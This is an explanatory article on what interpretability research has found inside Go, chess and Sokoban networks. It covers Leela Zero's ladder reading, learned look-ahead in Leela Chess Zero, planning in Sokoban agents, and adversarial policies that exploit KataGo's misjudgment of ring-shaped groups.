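All these numbers are for ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. A convolutional layer applies the same formula at every point without rotating it, so the network had to learn each of the four directions separately, whereas a human who understands one ladder also understands its mirror image. The network's policy is about equally accurate in all four directions. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on the ladder experiments with Du, found that each of the other directions seems to have its own early breaker signal with a large effect.

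The boards also cover only two starting lengths, because the network judged ladders much less accurately when the part already on the board was shorter or longer. Du attributes the network's trouble with longer ladders to its training. Players rarely play a ladder out, since both sides can see the result, so self-play produces few long examples. A person who plays out the moves should find a long ladder easier, because fewer moves remain to be read. Leela Zero found long ladders harder, which is further evidence that it learned what ladders typically look like and not a general procedure.

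### From the early signal to the move

After block 4, the influence of the breaker spreads over much of the network. Du measured each block's direct effect on the ladder move, excluding any effect through later blocks. The blocks before block 10 had almost no direct effect, most of the middle ones had a little, and the late ones had more. When there was no breaker, some late blocks counteracted the others by lowering the probability of the ladder move. Researchers have seen the same thing in a language model and suspect that such parts keep the output from becoming too extreme, but this is unconfirmed.

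Du used the logit lens, a technique from the study of language models, to see how the whole policy develops. The technique feeds the activations after each block into the layers that normally compute the policy at the end. The output showed the outline of the position even after block 0. On two example boards, the best moves stood out by block 10, but the output as a whole came close to the final policy only after block 30.

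The comparison used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over 50 positions from real games. The divergence is the sum over all moves of p log(p/q), where p is a move's final probability and q is its probability at the earlier block. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the final policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the earlier one gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes that Du used the logit lens only to compute such measures. A single number can show that the policy is converging, but not which moves have a high probability at an early block and a low one at a later block.

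The logit lens can work only if channels keep roughly the same meaning from block to block, and many in Leela Zero do. Some carry the positions of the stones through the entire network. Channel 166 resembles the policy throughout, and as early as the output of block 0 it is active only on empty points. Other channels lose their content partway through and take on a new role.

Passing and the value were harder to locate because they concern the whole board, not a particular point. Du examined the weights of the last layers and found that the network computes the policy from two grids, one of which is shifted down one row from the board. This shift leaves the top row of that grid free, and the network stores most of the information about passing there.

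The second grid also affects the pass probability slightly, mainly through its third row from the bottom. Du inferred that the policy should favour passing more when the good moves lie on that row. To test this, Du built an artificial position with this property and compared all four rotations of it. The rotations are equivalent in Go, and the policy for ordinary moves was essentially the same on all of them. But the pass probability was two to three times as high when the good moves were near the bottom as in the other three rotations.

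This is the strongest evidence in the study that Du understood part of the mechanism, because Du used the weights to predict an error that nobody had seen in the network's play. The rotation checks that researchers use on chess engines could have found the same inconsistency only if someone had thought to compare the pass probability on such a position, and the checks would not have explained it.

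To produce the value, the network computes 256 numbers from a single board-shaped grid. Six of these raise the value, 49 lower it, and the remaining 201 have almost no effect. The weights leading to the six form a checkerboard across the grid, and those leading to the 49 form another, shifted by one column. Checkerboard patterns are a common fault in networks for images, where they usually come from layers that skip points. Leela Zero has no such layers, and the cause of its pattern is unknown.

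### Sharing the work with search

Du's experiments left out search, but players had already tested what Leela Zero's network and search each contribute to reading ladders. In the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020), an Australian amateur who writes as xela tried seven successive networks with 2,000 visits per position. In each of two positions, White could start a ladder against a black stone in the lower left. Starting it was the only good move in the first position, where the ladder worked, but a mistake in the second, where black stones in the upper right broke it.

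| Network | Blocks | Policy for ladder move if it works | Policy for ladder move if it is broken | Right choice if it works? | Right choice if it is broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | No | Yes |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | Yes | Yes |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | Yes | No |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | Yes | No |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | Yes | No |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | Yes | Yes |

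The first six networks gave the ladder move almost the same probability whether or not the ladder worked. Only the 40-block network's policy distinguished the two positions. The smaller networks needed search to tell them apart.

Search did find the correct move with networks 57 and 91. In the broken ladder, the search with network 57 gave the ladder move 494 visits before settling on another move. Network 45 chose the same corner move in both positions, so its correct answer in the broken ladder did not depend on the ladder. In the working ladder, it still chose the corner move after a million visits, of which 967,909 went to that move and 13,831 to the ladder.

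The networks of 10 to 20 blocks were stronger players than these, but they did worse on the broken ladder. With network 116, a search starting from the ladder move gave just 34 visits to Black's correct reply, pulling the stone out of atari, because the policy assigned it a probability of only 6 per cent. Those visits followed the chase partway across the board, where the value output still gave White a 79 per cent chance of winning, and the search turned to other replies. The policy's selectivity saved many visits, but it also kept the search from following the ladder as far as the breaker.

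The value output can change very late in a ladder. Near the end of the working ladder, network 91 still gave Black a 69 per cent chance of winning. After White's next stone, it gave White a 100 per cent chance. A search that stops one move too early can therefore return the opposite result.

When Black had to decide whether to run from the working ladder, the policy again determined how far the search read. With networks 57, 91 and 116, the search followed the ladder to the end before rejecting the escape. With networks 157 and 173 it rejected the escape after a few steps, and with network 258 it never visited the escape. Once Black had pulled the stone out in one of these variations, though, the policy often strongly favoured continuing to run. The forum tester attributes this to the self-play training games, in which strong versions seldom start a bad ladder, so a player who has started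 to run is usually right to continue.

The 40-block network's result comes from one ladder with two arrangements of the corners. Another player in the thread pointed out that the network might have learned only that a black stone in the upper right is good for Black. He suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer worked, to see whether the policy changed at the right place. Nobody in the thread reported running this test. Du's pairs, which vary the position of the breaker, make his explanation unlikely, but an average over 50 pairs doesn't show how sharply the policy changes where the breaker stops working.

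Dave Sigaty, a strong amateur in Tokyo, found a failure in a later Leela Zero network, number 266. White starts the working ladder, and Black replies with a stone in the upper right that breaks it. White should now return to the lower left and finish the capture. After 1.3 million visits, Leela Zero's top choice was still to answer in the upper right, and only three visits had tested what happens if Black then runs. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, the search lowered its estimate of White's winning chances within 2,000 visits. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position within 252 visits, as expected, since its input includes the ladder's status.

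Even with a good policy on the current board, the engine can misread ladders that arise later in its search. The search tree stores results separately for each position, so a ladder solved in one variation has to be solved again in another, where it may receive only a few visits.

The distance information must travel across the board can't alone explain why larger networks read ladders better. A 20-block network can carry information 40 lines, twice what a full board requires, and in the 40-block network the breaker signal appears within the first five blocks. Both facts count against the forum tester's guess that a 20-block network is still too small to take in the whole board. The extra blocks may help turn the early signal into a move, or the larger network may have learned the signal because it had trained on more games. Du proposed examining earlier versions of Leela Zero to find when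 it acquired the ability. Judging by the table, that search could start between networks 173 and 258.

### Newer networks

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Du's patching experiments on a newer Go network. KataGo would be hard to study this way even without its ladder inputs, because Wu's global pooling links distant points directly. The argument that information moves at most two lines per block therefore doesn't apply.

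*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports the closest later work, a probing experiment on two ten-block networks trained on a million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, and the other had three of its blocks replaced with transformer blocks. The researchers froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether a stone in a ladder would escape. The 1,655,000 ladders came from real games and were split equally between escapes and captures.

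On 166,500 separate test ladders, the convolutional network's extra output was right 59.15 per cent of the time and the mixed network's 80.01 per cent. The output had to be near 1 for an escape or −1 for a capture, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as wrong. Guessing could therefore score below 50 per cent, so the 59.15 per cent is hard to judge by itself. The difference between the two networks is more informative. Both can carry information across the entire board in ten blocks, but ladder outcomes were much easier to read from the mixed network, which has transformer blocks.

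The experiment doesn't show whether either network uses that information to choose moves, or whether the mixed network has anything like channel 118. A transformer block could compare a ladder with a distant stone without passing a signal along the diagonal, so the mixed network's method may be quite different from Leela Zero's.

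## Does the network itself look ahead?

Du's experiments suggest that Leela Zero's network evaluates a ladder without playing out the chase. But a shortcut works well for ladders, because the stones along one diagonal usually decide them. In fights without such a shortcut, the network might work through some of the future moves within a single pass, without external search. Researchers call this learned look-ahead.

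Training a policy network to imitate the search may or may not teach it to look ahead. The network could use thousands of heuristics, such as preferring knight moves in chess that attack two pieces at once, because these are often good whatever follows. It could also compute what follows. Either method would lower the training error, and both could lead to the same move.

### Telling look-ahead from heuristics

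If a network looks ahead, its activations must represent later moves, and changing that representation should change the move it plays now. A probe can test only whether the representation exists.

Even a network that meets both conditions may not be searching. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as producing several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. A network could follow one line several moves deep without comparing it with any other.

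Most of the evidence comes from chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, for practical reasons. The chess site Lichess publishes millions of puzzles, each with one winning move and the best continuation for both sides, so researchers know which future moves to look for. The chess network in these studies keeps separate activations for each square and computes a move's probability from just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. The same two squares for a future move are therefore an obvious place to look for signs of it. Sokoban has no opponent, so researchers can compare a suspected plan directly with what the player does later.

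### How the choice of puzzles shapes the result

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy of Leela Chess Zero without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer, and its policy alone is rated above 2,600 on Lichess. They first retrained it slightly to ignore earlier positions, because they wanted to alter boards and couldn't easily invent a matching history for each one.

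In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the first move is to g6 and the third is to h4.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles whose best line has at least three moves. To remove the easy ones, they dropped any puzzle in which a much weaker chess network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave one of those moves less than 50 per cent, since a network that fails a puzzle may not represent the best line. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, which makes the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent.

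These filters make look-ahead more likely but can't guarantee it. The large network has more than 200 times as many parameters as the weak one and may simply have better heuristics, as Leela Zero's largest network seems to have for ladders.

The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the second move lands on the same square as the first, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. This was true of only 47 per cent of the original puzzles. Most of the effects Jenner and colleagues found are clearly weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ. Their experiments can therefore show that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game.

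### The square of a move that nobody has played yet

For activation patching, each puzzle needed a second board on which the winning move fails for a subtle reason. A program tried a few hundred small changes per puzzle, each adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a change only if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10 per cent while the weak network's policy hardly changed. From the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the weak network's policy least.

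The researchers then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the early layers, the largest effect came from the square that differed between the boards. In the last layers, it came from the landing square of the first move, which the network uses to compute that move's probability. In the layers between, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

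The researchers found no similar effect on the square of the opponent's move in between, and they are unsure why. They suggest the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much processing.

The h4 square could matter to the network without any look-ahead. The rook can move there immediately, and a heuristic about open lines towards the king might store its result on that square. Patching a whole square can't rule this out, so the researchers also studied how information moves between squares.

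### Information from later moves to earlier ones

A transformer moves information between squares through components called attention heads. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other. The board has 64 squares, so each head computes 4,096 weights. This network has 360 heads.

Patching the heads one at a time showed that head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of that size would turn a probability of 50 per cent into 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

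Other heads link squares according to how the pieces move. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, they used puzzles with lines longer than three moves and blocked the information leaving the piece's new square through the heads for that type of piece. They left open the connection to the square where the piece starts, so that the network could still register the third move.

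In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the strongest evidence that the network looks ahead, because its preference for the winning move depended on what a piece would do from a square it had not yet reached.

The researchers also built a probe that copies the way an attention head compares two squares. Its score for a candidate square y is

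score(y) = (U hᵧ) · (V h₁)

where

- hᵧ is the list of 768 activations for square y;
- h₁ is the same list for the landing square of the first move;
- U and V are tables of fitted weights that reduce each list to 32 numbers;
- the dot means multiplying the two short lists number by number and adding up the results.

The probe predicts that the third move will be on the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right in 92 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for the same network with random weights. Such accuracy is possible only because the lines are nearly forced. If the opponent had several good replies, the current board wouldn't determine the third move.

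Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the network uses information about its own second move when choosing its first. However, they examine only the best line of each puzzle, and they don't reveal the complete procedure that produces the first move.

### Five moves ahead, and two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines in the same network. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the square where the fifth move landed affected the network's choice of first move. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved, but close to zero when the fifth move captured on the square where the fourth had landed.

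Cruz used 2,200 longer puzzles to test for the seventh move. Patching had a small effect, and a probe for the landing square did only slightly better than it did on a random network. The evidence for lookahead is convincing only up to the fifth move, though Cruz describes the network as processing positions up to seven moves ahead.

Head 12 also carries information from the fifth move to the first in some puzzles. It seems to respond to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five. This suggests that the network can reuse a procedure at different depths, although some types of puzzle don't fit the pattern.

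In three-move puzzles, however, the head matters mainly after sacrifices, and more when the line ends in checkmate. No single head stands out when the first two moves land on different squares. The earlier study's most striking result therefore applies to one kind of tactic, and it is much less clear how the network handles the others. Cruz also accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

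In a separate experiment, Cruz looked for signs that the network considers alternative moves. He searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation of each. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other.

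The network seems to represent both lines. But the probabilities in a policy add up to one, so lowering the probability of one candidate move raises the rest. The result is therefore consistent with a network that compares the lines, and also with one that evaluates each separately and relates them only through the final probabilities. Head 12 appeared to carry information within each line but not between them, which fits separate evaluation better.

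### Finding the right move and then dropping it

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles the network solves, so they could not study cases where look-ahead succeeds but the network still plays the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases. They used the logit lens, as Du did on Leela Zero, but read off the complete policy after every layer.

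The policies differ a great deal from layer to layer. In one puzzle that the network solves, the top move changes from a queen move to various captures, then to a check that loses the queen, and later to a rook move. The winning knight sacrifice is briefly the top move in the middle layers and has a probability of 88 per cent after the last layer. When the researchers had the layers' policies play one another, the Elo rating was 609 after the first layer, around 1,000 in the middle of the network, 1,670 after the fourteenth layer and 2,268 after the last.

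The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer favors the winning move but the final policy doesn't. Using filters like those of the earlier study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so 27 per cent of the combined set were forgotten. The share is much smaller without those filters. The network solves 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the reported results imply that about 450, or 4.5 per cent, are forgotten.

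In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the network's last component. This makes luck a less likely explanation, although with so many layers to check, one will sometimes rank the right move first by chance. The forgotten puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. Setting the same single weight in head 12 to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of them. A probe found the landing square of the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles.

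Of the forgotten puzzles, where the network drops the winning move, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent, the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one. In 97 per cent, the network's own value output is higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the replacement.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers apply a general preference for safe play. They used Stockfish's evaluation terms to find directions in the activations that make the policy more or less cautious. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats near the end of the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in the general set but failed 129 that it had solved before.

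Some of this gain is unrelated to forgetting. The change also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, probably because puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves. But it recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, so the preference for safety does seem to explain many of those cases.

The training objective favoured the winning moves over the safer ones in the forgotten puzzles. The researchers ran the self-play search on every one of these puzzles to see what target it would have given the policy, and the winning move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average. The network had therefore generalised badly, perhaps from ordinary games in which caution helps. With enough search, the complete engine also finds the winning move, but it needs more visits than it would with the policy from the layer before the last.

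Finding an algorithm inside a network isn't enough to predict the network's moves. A researcher who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly expected the network to play the winning move in the forgotten puzzles. The moves alone could also mislead, because they might suggest that the network couldn't calculate that far. To predict the move, a researcher has to trace how the look-ahead result affects the output and what competes with it along the way.

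### Plans that an experimenter can rewrite

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a small convolutional network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without imitating a search. The network runs its three layers three times before each step and carries its activations over to the next. Its plans can therefore develop over several steps, whereas the chess network has only one pass.

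The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which a box will next leave it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probe for a square used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, and it did far better than a probe on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

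To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. A probe's weights for an answer such as "left" form a list of 32 numbers, and adding this list to a square's activations pushes them towards that answer. The researchers added the list for "never" to squares along the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random lists of similar size.

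| Edited layer | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates of the random edits varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the player's route. The contrast is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

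Bush and colleagues count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The edits are good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is mainly examples in which it drops a blocked route and finds a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. As the network ran, the decoded plan predicted the player's later moves better, so the extra computation improved the plan.

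Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed its actual movement in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. Edits that would have left a box stuck often failed. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers counted a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious dead end.

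Edits to the player's own direction worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent or more in the hand-built levels. Those levels always had a second workable route, and the researchers who used them edited several squares at once. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the activations elsewhere still encoded the old plan. They think this conflict explains some of the failures. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

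The player sometimes walks in circles early in a level. The decoded plan changed 60 per cent faster during these loops than at other times, which suggests that the loops give the network more time to compute before a push that it can't undo.

The two groups disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think its planning strongly resembles an algorithm that extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate values for competing plans and no mechanism that chooses between them. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network keeps improving a single plan, which isn't search in their sense. Both accounts fit a network that builds routes piece by piece and repairs them when they fail. Neither group has shown that the network holds two complete plans and picks the better one.

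### From chess and Sokoban to Go

The chess network learned from search results, as Go networks do, but it is a transformer. The main Sokoban networks are convolutional, like Leela Zero, but they learned without search and can compute over many steps. Both Sokoban groups also tested a ResNet, a convolutional network made of residual blocks like Leela Zero's. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in theirs. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that affected their ResNet's moves, but their other main findings didn't hold for it. So neither a convolutional design nor training on search results prevents a network from learning to plan. Leela Zero is convolutional and learned from search results, but the only published test of its look-ahead seems to be Du's study of ladders.

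The ladder result provides little evidence about shorter look-ahead. A network that could look five moves ahead would still be unable to follow a ladder across the board, but it might use that ability in a capturing race or to decide whether a group can make two eyes.

The chess experiment could be adapted to such fights. Researchers would collect problems that have a forced solution and that a large Go network solves without search but a small one doesn't. They would add or move one stone so that the solution fails, then patch the activations at the point of the third move. Go adds a complication because both players often want the same point, and a point that matters two moves from now may already matter. The best problems would be those in which the third move is played on a point that is occupied at the start and becomes empty only after a capture. A heuristic for the current position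 would be unlikely to mark that point as a place to play.

Researchers could also look for forgotten solutions in Go by recording Leela Zero's top-ranked move after each of its 40 blocks. If correct moves appeared and then vanished in the late blocks, some of the engine's mistakes would come from overriding a good answer rather than failing to find one. KataGo's transformer networks from 2026 might allow a closer comparison with chess if they keep separate activations for each point of the board. During play, search could still recover a solution that the policy drops, given enough visits, as it does in chess.

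## Why do superhuman engines misjudge groups that form a ring?

More search corrects many of a network's mistakes, but KataGo can use ten million visits on a move and still lose a huge group that a weak amateur would have saved. The group forms a ring around some enemy stones. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo had been public for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the weakness. Researchers found it by training another program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim.

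### Training the adversary

In self-play, an engine learns from both sides of every game. Wang and colleagues instead had their adversary play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and trained the adversary only on positions where it was to move. Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

They also changed the search. An ordinary engine predicts the opponent's replies with its own policy, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search selects its own moves by the usual formula, but on the victim's turns it runs the victim's network and draws a reply at random from the victim's policy. Suppose only one reply defeats a trap, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 5 per cent. A self-play search that found the reply would abandon the trap, but in the adversary's search the trap works on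 19 visits out of 20.

This method treats the victim as if it didn't search. A more exact version runs the victim's full search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the computation by the victim's visit count, so the researchers used it sparingly. The adversary can't read KataGo's weights. It only runs the network on positions it chooses, which anyone who downloads KataGo can do. It wins by playing legal moves, whereas Lan and colleagues added stones to the board themselves.

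The adversary started as a six-block network with random weights, while the final victim's network had 40 blocks. It would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so its first opponents were early, weak KataGo networks. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger network, and later to the same network with more visits.

A high win rate alone wouldn't prove that KataGo has a blind spot, because a stronger program would also win. The researchers therefore looked for a rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary.

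### The passing trick

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring its territory, while the adversary's corner counted in full. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when that network played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

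Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games, since two humans would have agreed to remove the dead stones. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as an input and played with its options for more human-like play turned off. Tony Wang added in an online discussion that KataGo can detect that passing loses, but only with enough search.

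The reply is right that KataGo made a losing move under the rules it was playing by. But the error was about when to stop playing, so it provides little evidence of how KataGo judges a fight. It also disappears quickly as KataGo searches more. Against KataGo with eight visits, the adversary won 15 per cent of games with its standard search and 88 per cent with the more exact version.

The researchers fixed the error with a hand-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched engine was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits.

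However, the patch created a new weakness. In a *seki*, opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. The patched KataGo often had no other move. In one example, playing there turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5.

### The ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. It lures KataGo into surrounding a group until KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then takes away the ring's liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere, and captures all of it. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without search by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

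Giving KataGo more search lowered the adversary's win rate only slowly. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. At 4,096 visits, it won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched version and 97.3 per cent against the original, so the patch did not cause the weakness. It won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million could be between about 58 and 84 per cent. By comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that this network surpasses the best humans from about 128 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

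Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computing that KataGo's training had used, but less than 2 per cent as many games. Each game took more computing towards the end because the victim was searching up to 131,072 visits per move. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computing, won 94 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

The adversary loses to amateurs, including novices who played it on a public Go server. Its own search also matters surprisingly little. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more may even have hurt. It seems to win by following a plan that works against KataGo rather than by reading further ahead.

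Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the plan by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90 per cent of his games on the KGS server, without computer help, against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He won even after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Because the plan still worked with a different player and different opponents, the weakness must be general enough for a person to describe and use, rather than an exact sequence of moves that happened to upset one network.

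The adversary did less well against other engines, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs. A 3.5 per cent win rate corresponds to an Elo rating about 575 points below the opponent's. An ordinary player with that rating would be very strong, but the adversary loses to novices. Wu tried Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third engine, MiniGo, on test positions and found that all of them badly misjudged rings. He suspects the adversary did worse against these engines mainly because it hadn't trained against them.

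### Certain until the last move

For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one randomly chosen game, the estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

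Wang and colleagues measured the error in KataGo's win predictions as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. When KataGo gives itself a 99 per cent chance of winning, the error is 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses. In games the adversary won, the average error at 4,096 visits stayed well above the level for normal self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

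The late collapse helps explain why search is such a weak defence. If the ring has eight liberties left, the adversary needs eight moves to capture it and KataGo makes seven in between, so the capture lies 15 moves deep in the search tree. The network rates the positions before the capture as winning for KataGo, so the search's averages don't show the danger. Extra visits failed for the same reason in Husna and Müller's endgame problems.

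The researchers looked for the error inside the network by comparing two boards that differed by one stone. The ring was closed on one board and broken by the missing stone on the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

The researchers then ran the closed ring through a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. Its activations differed from the older network's in much the same channels that had changed when the ring was broken.

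This is a good lead, but Wang and colleagues did not patch any activations, whereas Du did for ladders, so the channels may not affect KataGo's evaluation. Copying those channels from the broken ring to the closed one would show whether KataGo's confidence falls. The comparison also shows only where the network's activations for the two boards begin to differ, not what the network computes there.

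### Counting round in circles

Wu has proposed an explanation based on how convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring points. In a row of connected stones, some channels could carry a running total of liberties from left to right, adding each stone's liberties along the way, while other channels carry a total from right to left. Once both totals have crossed the row, the network can combine them at any stone to get the liberties of the whole group.

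In simplified form, the number that stone *i* passes on at layer *t* is

m(i, t) = ℓ(i) + m(i − 1, t − 1)

where ℓ(i) is the number of liberties that stone *i* contributes, and m(i − 1, t − 1) is the number its neighbour passed on one layer earlier. In a row, the first stone has no neighbour behind it, so the totals stop growing once the reports have travelled the full length. The same is true of a group with branches, as long as no branch leads back to another.

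A ring has no first stone, so a network that passes liberty counts from stone to stone can count the same liberties more than once. Suppose a ring has 20 stones and six liberties. After 20 layers, the counts have gone around the ring once and the total is six. After 40 layers, they have gone around twice and the total is 12. Now suppose the ring is in a capturing race with an enemy group inside it that has eight liberties. The side that runs out of liberties first loses its stones. The ring should lose because it has only six liberties, but a network that counts 12 would predict that it wins.

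Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, described the same error as walking along a group in every direction, counting eyes or liberties until there is nowhere left to go, which never happens on a ring. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a network of points and forget to keep a list of the points already visited, so the code fails on loops even though it works on anything shaped like a tree.

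A network could learn a method that handles loops, but the method would require storing more information, and self-play provides little pressure to learn it. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. The small ring of stones around a single eye causes no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears in almost every game.

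The best evidence for this idea comes from edited boards. Wu found that KataGo misjudged a surrounded group when the surrounding stones formed a closed ring, but not when he broke the ring with a crosscut, where two black and two white stones meet diagonally so that neither pair connects. The inner group was still surrounded after the change, so being surrounded was not enough to cause the error. The error didn't depend on whether the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

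These boards show that the closed loop matters, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice. It might instead have learned that large connected groups are safe. Wu said in 2023 that he was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation, that the misjudgment comes from a convolutional network combined with too few examples, but that he had no direct confirmation of the counting error.

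The simplest version of the double-counting explanation is hard to reconcile with KataGo's input, which includes exact liberty counts up to three. The network therefore receives the ring's true count in the last moves before the capture, yet it often remains confident almost to the end. If double counting is the cause, the network must be giving more weight to its own total, or to a mistaken count of eyes, than to the exact number in its input.

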